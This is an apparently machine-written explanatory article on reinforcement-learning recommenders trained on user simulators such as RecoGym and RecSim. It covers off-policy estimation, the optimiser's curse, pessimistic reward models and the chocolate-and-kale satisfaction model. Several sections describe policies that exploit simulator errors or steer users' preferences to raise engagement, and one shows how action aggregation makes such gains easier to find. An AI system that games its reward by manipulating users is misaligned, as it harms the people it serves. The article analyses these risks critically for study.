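# User simulators for training recommender systems, and the incentive to change what users want

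## How recommenders are trained on simulated users, and when changing a user pays

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as videos on YouTube, films on Netflix or advertisements on a news site. Most recommenders predict how the person will respond to each item right now and show the items with the best predicted responses. Researchers have also built recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks or viewing time.

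Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of trial and error, which is slow, costly and sometimes harmful when done on real customers. Researchers therefore often use a user simulator, a program that receives recommendations and returns clicks, viewing times and other responses in place of real users. The simulator contains a user model, which is a set of assumptions about what users want, how they choose and how they change. A recommender that earns high engagement from simulated users may have served them well, exploited a mistake in the user model, or changed the users so that they are easier to engage, and researchers can't tell which from the engagement score alone.

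### Recommendation as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which represents repeated choices where the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Heckerman and Brafman, 2005) applied it to an online bookshop, and *RecoMind* (2025) applies it to engagement within a session on web-scale platforms. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines the model's parts for recommenders that show several items at once, as follows.

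The state, s, describes the user at a given moment. It includes fairly stable features such as demographics and declared interests, along with the time of day and a summary of past recommendations and how the user responded to them. The action, A, is a slate, the set or list of items shown to the user at one time. The reward, R(s, A), is the expected engagement with the slate. The transition probability, P(s′ | s, A), is the chance that the user moves to state s′ after seeing slate A. It depends on whether the user picks anything, what she picks, and how the pick changes her. A choice model, the part of the user model that gives the probability of picking each item, covers the first two. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much future engagement counts.

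A policy, π, is the rule by which the recommender chooses what to show, given the history so far. Its value from state s is

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words: engagement now, plus the discounted value of wherever the user ends up. If γ is 0 the second term vanishes and the best policy is myopic, which means that it maximises only the response to the current recommendation. With γ at 0.9, a click ten steps away counts for about a third of a click today; with γ at 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths. A long-horizon policy maximises total engagement over many future steps, so its score depends on what state it leaves the user in.

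Researchers presented this as an advantage long before it became a concern. Shani and colleagues describe a shop that can suggest either a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of a sale, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. The camera may still be the better suggestion, because camera buyers come back for accessories. They also noticed that readers of Roger Zelazny, a science fiction author who drew on mythology, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu myths, while buyers of mythology did not seem to go on to buy Zelazny. The camera example involves no change in anyone's tastes, but the Zelazny example might. Those readers may have liked myths all along, or the novels may have given them the taste, and a record of purchases is consistent with either explanation.

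Tastes are part of the user's latent state, the features that the recommender cannot observe directly. Strictly speaking, the recommender therefore faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process and has to rely on a summary of the user's history. The signals are also noisy. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely known simulation platform, gives the example of a listener who switches off a recommended song, either because she dislikes it or because someone rang the doorbell.

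A recommender can learn to steer users' preferences without observing them or representing them internally. If more clicks tend to follow certain sequences of slates, training will favour those sequences, whether the clicks come from a change in the user's tastes or from something else.

### The limits of logged data

Platforms could skip the simulator and train recommenders on their enormous logs of what they showed and how people responded, but a log covers only the slates that the old policy chose to show. In the RecSim paper, Ie and colleagues point out that static data sets give no easy way to predict the effect of actions that nobody took. They add that a log from a myopic recommender is unlikely to resemble what the long-horizon policy of interest would do.

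Statisticians have a standard correction, inverse propensity scoring. Suppose the old policy π₀ produced n logged cases, each with a context x, an action a and a reward r. The estimated value of a new policy π is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ r · π(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

If the new policy would show an item twice as often as the old one did, each logged response to that item counts double. The estimate is right on average as long as the old policy gave every relevant item some chance of appearing, but any single estimate can be far off.

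*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021), a position paper largely from the advertising company Criteo, gives an example of a site with about a million items, a thousand equally common contexts and a billion logged impressions. The site's policy shows the item it currently rates best 99% of the time and a random other item 1% of the time. Each context then has a million impressions, of which ten thousand go to random items, so hardly any of these items is shown more than once. If they all have a true click rate of 1%, about a hundred will get a click on their only showing. Each was expected to be shown only 0.01 times, so dividing one click by 0.01 gives an estimated click rate of 10,000%. An optimiser that trusts these estimates will pick one of the hundred items that happened to get a click.

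Slates make the variance much worse. According to *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016), the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the ratio π/π₀, which can be as large as the number of possible slates. A thousand items can form about 990 trillion ordered slates of five. The new policy would never show most of the logged slates, so most of the weights are zero and most of the data is wasted, as *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) describes. Sequences add still more variance because the weights multiply across steps. If the two policies differ by a factor of two at each step, the weight on a run of thirty steps can reach 2³⁰, or about a billion. Analysts can cap the weights to reduce the variance, but this biases the estimate.

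*RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) proposed using a simulator, which needs no weights because it returns a response to any recommendation. But where the logs contain nothing about a slate, that response comes from the assumptions in the user model. The simulator therefore removes the variance but may introduce bias, which is harder to detect.

Experimenting on real people would avoid both problems, but comparing two systems that way takes weeks, and a learner that starts from scratch begins by recommending at random. Shani and colleagues wrote, "No commercial site will deploy a system with such behavior." In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) add that an unsafe policy could have side effects on the people exposed to it while it is still learning.

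How much the simulator's assumptions matter depends on how the results are used. Aouali and colleagues describe two uses. In the modest one, engineers use the simulator as a sanity check on a learning method, and if the method can master the artificial world, they train it afresh on real logs. In the ambitious one, they fit the simulator to past data and directly deploy the policy that performs best in it. Aouali and colleagues concede that the ambitious use is probably too idealistic, and they discuss the objection that a good enough simulator would need an understanding of users as complex as the recommender itself. Ie and colleagues say they do not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in RecSim.

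### Three sources of reward

The legitimate way for the policy to earn reward is to learn what the simulated user already likes and recommend it. Real users with the same tastes would also engage with those recommendations.

Simulator exploitation means gaining reward from a feature of the user model that is false of real users. For example, if simulated users never get bored, a policy could show them the same popular video forty times in a row and collect forty clicks. Real users would soon stop clicking. The difference between a policy's results on simulated users and on real ones is called the sim-to-real gap. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built as autonomous agents, lists overfitting to a simulator's quirks as an open problem, since it makes agents score better offline than they will in use. The survey also warns that small errors in the simulated response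 can compound when each response feeds into the next recommendation. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors in how the simulated world changes from errors in how it assigns reward. Leaving out boredom is an error of the first kind, and counting an accidental click as satisfaction is an error of the second.

Induced preference shift is a change in a user's preferences caused by the recommendations they see. The policy gets more engagement because the user now wants different things.

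Making a simulator more accurate stops a policy from exploiting its errors, but does not prevent induced preference shift. If real people's tastes change in response to what they see, a perfectly accurate simulator will reproduce that change, and a long-horizon policy will gain reward from it both in simulation and on the live site. Carroll and colleagues trained a policy directly on the simulated users who served as ground truth in their experiment, so there was no modelling error to exploit, and the policy still drove those users far from their starting preferences. They had chosen a set-up in which shifting users would increase the policy's reward. Their result shows that accuracy does not protect against preference shift, but leaves open how often real platforms create the same incentive.

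The two problems can also occur together. If a user model makes tastes far easier to change than they really are, the policy learns to change simulated users' tastes in a way that would fail on real users.

### When a shift pays

A toy calculation shows when a recommender can get more clicks by changing a user. A session lasts T steps, with one item shown at each step. The user clicks her favoured kind of item with probability p and another kind with a lower probability, q. But each time she sees an item of the second kind, her probability of clicking a favoured item rises by d. The calculation is the same whether the second kind is alarming news stories that make her more interested in partisan commentary or beginners' chess lessons that make her more interested in chess matches.

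A policy that shows favoured items throughout can expect Tp clicks. A policy that begins with k unwelcome items and then switches can expect kq clicks from the opening and (T − k)(p + kd) from the rest. Subtract the one from the other and the gain is

k[(T − k)d − (p − q)].

Showing an unwelcome item causes an immediate loss of p − q and a later gain of (T − k)d, which comes from a small increase in each of the remaining steps. Showing these items is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the loss.

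With T = 30, p = 0.4, q = 0.1, d = 0.03 and k = 10, the opening yields 1 expected click. The user then clicks favoured items with probability 0.7, so the remaining 20 steps yield 14. The total is 15 expected clicks, against 12 for the policy that doesn't change her. For these values of T, p, q and d, k = 10 is the best choice.

When T is 11 or less, at most ten steps follow an unwelcome item. At 0.03 of a click per step, they add at most 0.3 of a click, which only offsets the 0.3 lost by showing the item, so no choice of k produces a gain. For longer sessions, the best available gain rises quickly with T, to 0.75 of a click at T = 20 and 3 clicks at T = 30. A lower discount factor has the same effect as a shorter session. In an endless session, one unwelcome item adds dγ/(1 − γ) discounted clicks, and with these numbers that exceeds the 0.3 lost only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

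A myopic policy never gives up clicks now to get more clicks later, however long the session. At every step it compares 0.1 with 0.4 and shows the favoured item. It can still change users, since the favoured items may have effects of their own. In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues found that a myopic policy pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

Suppose the simulator's author got d wrong in the same example, and real users' preferences don't change at all, so d is zero. The policy still shows unwelcome items for ten steps, then gets clicks at the old rate of 0.4, for a total of 9. It scored 15 in simulation, and a policy that didn't try to change users would have scored 12. To match that 12 with k = 10, the real effect has to be at least half of the assumed one.

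No one has fitted this illustrative model to data. Real users get bored and leave, click probabilities cannot exceed 1, and acquired tastes may fade within days. The right value of T is also unclear. Ie and colleagues cite studies in which the quality and number of advertisements changed how users responded to advertising over months. If effects on tastes last as long, changing a user's tastes could be worthwhile even if d is tiny.

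### Where the worry came from

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter raised the concern early, in *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017). They described a social network's feed as a reinforcement learner whose environment includes the user's mental state, which it can only partly observe. They argued that such a system could learn to manipulate people without its operators intending it. They compared this to a program that learned an Atari boxing game and found that it could win by trapping its opponent in a corner. A feed might find similar weaknesses in human behaviour. They gave examples, such as a system that disrupts a student's sleep to sell energy drinks, but reported no experiment.

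The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". In his view, people with extreme political views click more predictably, so an algorithm gets more clicks by making users more extreme. He attributed the resurgence of fascism, among other things, to such algorithms.

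That last step goes well beyond the incentive argument. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that existing ones do. The poster reasons that changing people is hard, so the gain from it would be much smaller than both the noise and the gain from matching the tastes people already have. The post also distinguishes changing what someone wants from telling her about something she would have wanted anyway, such as a new YouTube channel.

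In the toy example, noise can hide the gain from changing a user. Cutting d from 0.03 to 0.012 reduces the best possible gain in a thirty-step session from 3 clicks to about 0.07, while chance alone moves the number of clicks in a session by two or three. Telling the two policies apart reliably would take about eleven thousand sessions of each. A small live trial would miss the difference, but a large platform might detect it. A simulator can easily generate that many sessions, so noise protects simulated users much less than real ones. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) reports that a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise the paper's simulated readers.

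## RecoGym: simulated shoppers and advertising clicks

RecoGym, which Criteo released in 2018, simulates people who browse an online shop and then see adverts for its products on other websites. As far as the published descriptions show, the adverts can't change what these users want. That makes RecoGym a good place to start, because a policy can do badly there if its estimates are wrong, but it can't gain by changing users' tastes.

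### Shopping sessions and advertising sessions

A simulated user alternates between two kinds of session. In an *organic* session, she looks at products on the shop's own site, and the recommender doesn't influence what she views. In a *bandit* session, she visits a publisher's site, such as a newspaper, and the recommender picks one product at a time to advertise to her. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and sees only the result of the machine he plays. Similarly, the recommender gets feedback only on the adverts it shows.

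Rohde and colleagues illustrate this with six steps from the history of "user 10". She views products 104, 52 and 71, in that order, in the shop at steps 0 to 2. She then goes to a publisher's site, where the recommender advertises product 42 at step 3, and she ignores it. At step 4 it advertises product 52, which she viewed earlier, and she clicks. The click takes her back to the shop, where she views product 52 at step 5.

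A learning program runs through such histories using two commands from OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. The *reset* command creates a new random user. The *step* command takes the number of a product to advertise and returns four things: any products the user has just viewed in the shop, a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for none, a flag that marks the end of the user's browsing, and logging information. The first step after a reset takes no product and returns the user's opening organic session, so the recommender always has some data on the user before it chooses an advertisement. For user 10, this first step would return products 104, 52 and 71. A step with product 42 would then return a reward of 0 and no views, and a step with product 52 would return a reward of 1 and the new view of product 52.

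The reward doesn't include sales. Rohde and colleagues assume that a user who returns to the shop buys with a constant probability, so maximising clicks also maximises sales. This is convenient, but it means that a misleading advert that draws an idle click gets the same reward as an advert for something the user needs. User 10's click also counts, even though she might have gone back to product 52 without any advert. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021), a review from the travel site Booking.com, criticises RecoGym for making it hard to define other rewards, such as purchases, costs or a customer's lifetime value.

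### How far browsing predicts clicks

Many recommenders learn from organic data alone, on the assumption that people will click adverts for the kinds of things they browse. In RecoGym, researchers can set how true this is. Let Λ(u, a, t) be the log odds that user u views product a in the shop at time t, which makes the probability of a view 1/(1 + e^−Λ). The probability that she clicks an advert for the same product is

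Φ(u, a, t) = f(Λ(u, a, t) + ε(u, a, t)).

The function f converts interest in a product into a click rate. Because f is increasing, it affects how high the click rates are but not how the products rank. Clicks on adverts are rare. According to the website for the RecoGym challenge, a competition built on the simulator, even very good agents could expect a click rate of only a few percent.

The noise term ε, which has mean zero and variance σ_Φ², can change the order. It represents differences between how people browse and how they respond to adverts. For example, someone might enjoy looking at expensive watches but click only on adverts for socks.

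Suppose a user's log odds of viewing are −2 for a laptop and −3 for headphones, or probabilities of about 12% and 5%. With no noise, the laptop advert always has the higher click rate. If the noise is normally distributed and independent for each product, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the headphones have the higher click rate in about 8% of cases. With a standard deviation of 2, this rises to about 36%, which makes browsing a poor guide to which product to advertise.

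Rohde and colleagues describe how three kinds of agent, or learning program, should perform. A pure organic agent learns only from browsing and advertises the product with the highest estimated Λ. It should do well when the variance is small and badly when it is large, and more click data won't help because it doesn't use any. A pure bandit agent estimates click rates directly from past adverts. The variance doesn't affect it, but it needs a lot of data. By a rough calculation, it must show each of two adverts about two thousand times for click rates of 3% and 2% to differ by two standard errors.

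A combined agent starts by ranking products from browsing data, then uses clicks to correct the ranking. It may also assume that products related in browsing are related in advertising, so that a click on one advert raises its estimates for related products. Rohde and colleagues say the data would have to confirm this assumption. They expect the combined agent to beat the pure bandit agent until there is so much click data that browsing data adds nothing, but collecting that much is often not feasible.

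The paper sketches these expectations as curves but reports no measured results for any agent. The organisers of the RecoGym challenge told entrants that none of the baseline agents combined the two kinds of data, though one tutorial notebook did so in a basic way.

Nguyen-Thanh, Marinca and colleagues (2019) partly tested the prediction for combined agents in *Recommendation System-based Upper Confidence Bound for Online Advertising*. Their method estimates how a user will respond to each product from the records of similar users, then updates the estimate with that user's own clicks. In RecoGym it outperformed three standard bandit algorithms. This fits the prediction, but the comparison was easy. One of the three, UCB1, has to show every product once before it starts to choose, and a session is usually far too short for that. A bandit agent that pooled clicks from many users would make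 a harder comparison.

### What an advert can change

In the 2018 paper, adverts affect the user in two ways. A click sends her back to the shop, and seeing an advert many times can make her lose interest and become less likely to click, which is called *ad fatigue*. The simulator can include ad fatigue because the click rate Φ depends on the time t, and researchers can set how strong the effect of past exposure is. A long-horizon policy therefore has a reason to rotate its adverts to avoid losing clicks, but it has no way to make the user keener on anything.

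Users' interests may still drift for other reasons. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an adapted version of RecoGym with 10,000 products and up to 100 recommendations per user. Sixteen numbers represent a user's interests and another sixteen represent each product, and a closer match between the two makes a click more likely. After each step, the program adds random noise to the user's numbers. This noise does not depend on the product shown, so the choice of advert does not affect the direction in which the user's interests move.

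The paper gives this drift as the reason an agent cannot keep recommending the same product, but the formula doesn't support that. The noise has a scale of 0.1, while the initial interests have a standard deviation of 1, so a product that suits a user well at one step will nearly always suit her at the next.

Criteo's own code seems to work in a similar way. It has a setting called sigma_omega, where omega stands for a user's interests. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the RecoGym paper, describe those interests as changing over time. Neither the code nor their description suggests that adverts cause the change. Bernardi and colleagues complain that RecoGym offers little control over how users move from one state to another, and contrast it with RecSim, in which researchers can make a user's liking for a topic grow or fade.

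RecoGym matches the d = 0 case in the toy calculation, where trying to change the user only loses clicks. The user's interests drift at random, so the recommender has to track them but can't influence them.

### The optimiser's curse

A policy can still perform far worse in use than estimated, even if nobody's tastes change. Most RecoGym agents learn from the logs of another policy and then act without learning further, as recommenders on real platforms often do. A common approach is to fit a *reward model* to predict clicks and show the advert with the highest prediction. Lucky clicks can distort this choice, as they distorted inverse propensity scoring on the site with a million items, because the highest of many predictions is likely to be an overestimate.

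Suppose the old policy showed one advert 10,000 times and got 250 clicks, a rate of 2.5%. It also showed a hundred other adverts 50 times each, and each of these has a true click rate of 2%. They should average one click each, but there is an 83% chance that at least one gets four or more, an observed rate of at least 8%. A new policy that picks the advert with the highest observed rate would then replace the 2.5% advert with one whose true rate is 2%.

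The error comes from comparing a hundred individually unbiased estimates and keeping the highest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. It gets worse as the number of options grows. With ten rarely shown adverts instead of a hundred, the luckiest would reach four clicks only about one time in six.

The mechanism is the same as in simulator exploitation, with the reward model as the user model and RecoGym in place of real users. Engineers who fit a whole simulator to customer records face the same danger from errors in the learned customer model.

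### Ranking adverts by a cautious estimate

Jeunen and Goethals (2021), in *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation*, propose that the policy should mark down the predictions it has least reason to trust. It ranks adverts by a lower bound,

score(x) = μ(x) − α s(x),

where x describes a user and an advert, μ(x) is the predicted click rate, s(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction, and α sets how cautious to be. If α is 0, the policy trusts every prediction as it stands.

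In the example, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points for the well-tested advert and 3.8 for the lucky one. With α at 2, the well-tested advert scores 2.2% and the lucky one 0.3%, so the policy picks the better advert. With α at 1, the scores are 2.3% and 4.2%, so the policy still picks the lucky one.

Too much caution can also make the policy choose a worse advert. Suppose another advert has a true click rate of 5% and got 25 clicks from 500 showings. With α at 2, it scores about 3%, and the policy rightly chooses it. With α at 4, it scores 1.1% and the 2.5% advert scores 1.9%, so the policy goes back to the 2.5% advert simply because the previous policy showed it so often. The survey *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that the best value of α can be hard to find.

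Jeunen and Goethals use ridge regression, which predicts clicks from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. In its Bayesian form it has exact formulas for both the prediction and the uncertainty. If X is the table of features for all logged cases and λ is the strength of the penalty, then s(x)² is proportional to

xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

This uncertainty is small when the logs contain many cases that resemble x. It depends only on which adverts the old policy showed to whom, not on the clicks. Unlike inverse propensity scoring, the method doesn't require the probability that the old policy would show each advert.

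A Bayesian estimate already makes some allowance for luck, because it pulls surprising results towards a prior, the analyst's starting belief about click rates. An analyst who knew that the rarely shown adverts all have rates near 2% would put four clicks down to luck and need no further correction, but analysts seldom know this. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) notes that Bayesian methods need the prior in advance and often work only for particular kinds of model. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimate leaves some margin for a wrong prior.

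Jeunen and Goethals tested the idea by training reward models on logs they generated in RecoGym under a range of conditions. They compared policies that used the models' ordinary predictions with pessimistic policies, which used lower bounds with a tuned α. The pessimistic policies earned more clicks in a wide range of settings. The benefit was greatest when the old policy had shown little variety, the logs were small and there were many products to choose from. Under those conditions, many adverts have few showings, like the hundred in the example.

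Pessimism also narrowed the gap between a policy's predicted and actual clicks. This matters in advertising because a company that bases its bids on inflated click rates will overpay. The gap was easy to measure because the simulator could supply the true response to any advert. But those responses come from RecoGym's formula, so the evidence applies only to users who click according to it. Choosing α is also easier in a simulator than on a live site, because researchers can try many values without harming anyone.

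The method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues instead adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger the less often the user has seen a product. Both rules can be right, because the two kinds of learner have different chances to correct their mistakes. An agent that learns as it goes can recover from overrating an advert, since it will show the advert, get few clicks and lower its estimate. A policy trained on old logs and then left alone will keep overrating the advert until someone retrains it.

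Later researchers have extended the pessimistic approach. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* applies it to ranked lists, where Jeunen and Goethals had considered one recommendation at a time. On Criteo's *Decision Making* blog, Otmane Sakhi, Imad Aouali and colleagues present a pessimistic method that uses logs to evaluate and select policies as well as train them.

Jeunen and Goethals treat each recommendation as having no effect on later ones, and they leave open whether their findings apply to long-horizon policies. Such a policy also relies on predictions of how users will change, which can be wrong in the same way as predicted clicks. Pessimism might make the policy less likely to change users when the logs contain little evidence about the effect. But if the logs contain strong evidence that changing users increases the reward, the penalty for uncertainty would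 be small and the incentive to change them would remain.

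## RecSim: long-term satisfaction with nourishing and regretted content

RecSim, which Google released in 2019, lets researchers write simulated users who change in response to what they watch. An advert in RecoGym can at most tire the user, whereas a video in RecSim can leave her more or less satisfied with the service, or more interested in a topic, and this affects how she responds to later recommendations. A long-horizon policy can therefore gain by influencing her state, and in one of RecSim's example environments it does so by recommending things she won't regret.

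### The parts of a RecSim environment

RecSim, by Ie and colleagues, is a kit for building simulators. It divides each simulated environment into a few replaceable parts. The document model generates items, such as videos, songs or articles, with features such as topic, length and quality. The user model generates users with features such as interests, satisfaction and a time budget. The choice model determines how a user responds to the recommended items, and the transition model updates the user's state after she consumes one.

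In each round, the document model supplies candidate items. The simulator passes these to the recommender, along with whatever part of the user's state the researcher has made observable, and the recommender returns a slate. The choice model then samples the user's response based on her full state, including the latent part. The transition model updates her state, and the recommender receives the response. The recommender can estimate her latent state from her history and other users' histories.

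Researchers also decide what the user can see. For example, she might know a video's topic before choosing it but discover its quality only by watching.

Latent features matter even when users never change. In one case study, Ie and colleagues simulated users with fixed, hidden interests and counted their clicks. When interests mattered more than item quality, random recommendations had a click rate of 15.0%, and a greedy policy based on the average user's tastes reached 17.6%. UCB1, the bandit algorithm from the RecoGym comparison, tracked which topics each user clicked and reached 25.2%. When quality mattered about as much as interests, UCB1 barely beat the greedy policy (9.8% against 9.6%). Since these users' tastes can't change, UCB1's extra clicks come from learning what they already like.

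Ie and colleagues intend each RecSim environment to capture a particular aspect of user behaviour well enough to expose weaknesses in learning algorithms. They don't aim for a "perfect" simulator or expect anyone to deploy the policies it produces. They advise against using the supplied environments as benchmarks, except for research on the specific phenomenon that an environment represents. RecSim also treats each user separately, so users don't influence each other.

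RecSim helps researchers detect simulator exploitation by letting them train a policy on users who follow one choice model and test it on users who follow another. If the score collapses, the policy probably relied on details of the first model. The test won't catch a false assumption that both models share.

### Chocolate and kale

RecSim's programming tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019) builds an environment in which every item has a "kaleness" score k between 0 and 1. Items range from pure chocolate (k = 0), which people engage with heavily and later regret, to pure kale (k = 1), which is less exciting but leaves people more satisfied in the long run.

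The user first picks one item from the slate by a *logit* choice rule, with probability proportional to e^(1−k). Offered one pure chocolate item and one pure kale item, she picks the chocolate 73% of the time. With two chocolates and one kale, she picks a chocolate 84% of the time. The recommender has to leave most of the chocolate off the slate to get her to consume kale regularly.

Her choice then changes her *net kale exposure*, n, a running balance of the kale and chocolate she has consumed:

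n′ = βn + 2k − 1 + noise.

Pure kale adds 1 to the balance and pure chocolate subtracts 1. The forgetting factor β, between 0 and 1, determines how long the effect lasts. If β is 0.7, about half of an item's effect remains after two further items.

Satisfaction, s, is a logistic function of exposure, which keeps it between 0 and 1:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−τn)).

The sensitivity τ sets how strongly the balance affects her. If τ is 0, her satisfaction is always 0.5, whatever she consumes.

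Finally, she watches the item for a random number of seconds. The viewing time is *log-normal*, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The tutorial's text gives chocolate a mean log viewing time of μ_C, kale a lower mean of μ_K, and items in between a weighted average of the two. The code then multiplies this mean by the user's satisfaction. The displayed formula omits this step, but without it satisfaction would not affect viewing time and chocolate would always be best. Because satisfaction multiplies the mean log viewing time, small changes in satisfaction have large effects. With μ_C = 5, a rise in satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the typical viewing time of a chocolate item by 65%.

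The reward is the viewing time of the chosen item. Sessions have a fixed length, so a dissatisfied user watches less but never leaves early. The recommender observes every item's kaleness score exactly and the user's satisfaction with some noise. Real platforms would have to work out which items people will regret.

### Which diet earns more

Consider a user who consumes nothing but pure kale. Ignoring the noise, her exposure settles where n = βn + 1, so n = 1/(1 − β). On nothing but chocolate, it settles at −1/(1 − β). Putting these values into the satisfaction formula gives

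s_K = 1/(1 + e^(−τ/(1−β))) and s_C = 1/(1 + e^(τ/(1−β))).

The first divided by the second is e^(τ/(1−β)).

The expected value of a log-normal quantity is exp(m + σ²/2), where m is the mean of its logarithm and σ is the standard deviation. If kale and chocolate have the same σ, kale earns more when s_K μ_K is greater than s_C μ_C. Dividing and taking logarithms gives the condition

τ/(1 − β) > ln(μ_C/μ_K).

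The left side measures how much the user's diet affects her satisfaction, and the right side measures how much more engaging chocolate is. With β = 0.7, μ_C = 5 and μ_K = 4, the right side is about 0.223, so kale earns more only if τ is above about 0.067. The table shows the results for three values of τ.

| Sensitivity τ | Satisfaction, all kale | Satisfaction, all chocolate | Median viewing time per item, all kale | Median viewing time per item, all chocolate |
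|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 7.6 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| 0.067 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 9.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| 0.25 | 0.697 | 0.303 | 16.3 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

For simulated users with τ set to 0.01, constant chocolate beats constant kale by about 50%. Raising τ to 0.25 makes constant kale better by a factor of more than three. The learning algorithm and reward function are the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of τ determines which diet is better.

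At τ = 0.01 the learner could barely detect the effect of diet, because the satisfaction levels under the two diets differ by 0.017, while the noise in the recommender's reading has a standard deviation of 0.1.

If chocolate's viewing times vary more than kale's, chocolate's expected value rises and τ has to be higher for kale to win. The tutorial's slates affect this threshold less. The recommender picks three items from ten random candidates, so it can't offer a diet of pure kale or pure chocolate. The three highest scores average about 0.82 and the three lowest about 0.18, so both diets are less extreme and the threshold stays close to 0.067.

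Later researchers have used these simulated users to test their own algorithms. *FedSlate* (2024), for example, used them to test a federated recommender, which learns from several parties' data without pooling it. A good score in these tests shows that an algorithm can handle delayed effects of the size set by the chosen values of τ and β, but it isn't evidence that real users respond this strongly to the content they consume.

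### A reversal in the tutorial's code

In a copy of the tutorial on notebook.community, three statements in the code contradict the text. One updates exposure by subtracting 2k − 1 instead of adding it. The other two, which set the viewing time, give an item with k = 1 the mean and spread for chocolate instead of kale. If run, this code would make "kale" items keep the user watching longer and lower her satisfaction, while "chocolate" items would do the opposite.

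If the recommender showed one item at a time, it would face the intended trade-off with the labels swapped. It could learn an equally good policy, but if that policy kept users satisfied by showing items scored near 0, a researcher who trusted the labels would think it had learned to show them chocolate.

With slates of three, the reversal also makes the problem easier, because the recommender would no longer have to protect users from their own choices. The code's choice rule still matches the text, so users prefer items with low scores, but in the code those items raise satisfaction. Random slates would tend to raise satisfaction, whereas under the text's equations they would lower it.

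Perhaps someone wrote all three statements for a scale that ran from kale to chocolate and later renamed the variable. The mistake may be only in the tutorial and not in the environment packaged with RecSim. Researchers can check their own version by recording a user's satisfaction after a run of items with k = 1.

### Why the long-term effect is hard to learn

*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) uses the chocolate-and-kale model to study how well reinforcement learning finds slow effects. In the main experiment, engagement is normally distributed with a mean of 8s for chocolate and 2s for kale, β is 0.9, and τ is 0.25.

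The condition for constant diets is the same as before, because satisfaction again multiplies the mean. Here τ/(1 − β) is 2.5, well above ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39. On constant kale, satisfaction settles at 0.92 and each recommendation produces 1.85 units of engagement. On constant chocolate, satisfaction falls to 0.08 and each recommendation produces 0.61 units.

Mixing kale and chocolate produces more engagement than recommending only one of them. Mladenov and colleagues found that kale is the better recommendation when satisfaction is below a certain level, and chocolate is better above it. For example, repeating two kales and one chocolate produces average engagement of about 2.86 per recommendation, with satisfaction averaging 0.70. Maximising engagement therefore leaves the user less satisfied than she could be, because the extra engagement from chocolate makes up for some loss of satisfaction.

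This policy is hard to learn because a single recommendation has so little effect. The *advantage* of an action is the difference in long-run value between it and the next-best action. Advantages are small in this model, and when Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the satisfaction reading, the learner's estimates for chocolate and kale became almost indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were extremely poor.

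Their main remedy, *action aggregation*, makes the recommender repeat each choice k times (k here is a number of repeats, not a kaleness score). The small advantages then add up. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, five repeats can multiply an advantage by up to about 4.9. The cost is that the recommender can't switch promptly when the user's state changes. Mladenov and colleagues prove that this loses at most

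2kL/(1 − γ),

where L is the most that the long-run value of an action can change in one step. For five repeats and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1,000L, so the guarantee is only useful when users change very slowly.

Ie and colleagues tested aggregation with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. For each setting, they trained ten policies on 30,000 simulated recommendations apiece, then measured each policy on 100 runs of 1,000 recommendations. Aggregation improved the results by up to almost a factor of two at γ = 0.99. They report that it brought the policies close to what a learner could achieve if it observed satisfaction perfectly. Penalizing the recommender for switching between chocolate and kale helped less, and too large a penalty was worse than none.

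Mladenov and colleagues suspect that aggregation also improves the training data. The learner gathered this data by acting at random, and holding each random choice for several steps may produce more informative data than changing it every time. Another experiment used continuous kaleness scores and had the recommender nudge users towards a target score. It gave improvements of a similar size.

Holding recommendations fixed for several steps would work just as well for less welcome effects, such as changing a user's tastes. In the toy calculation at the start, noise could hide a small gain from such a change, and this technique would make the gain easier to find. Mladenov and colleagues list creating new interests, along with improving satisfaction, among the main attractions of reinforcement learning for recommenders.

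### Estimating the user model from data

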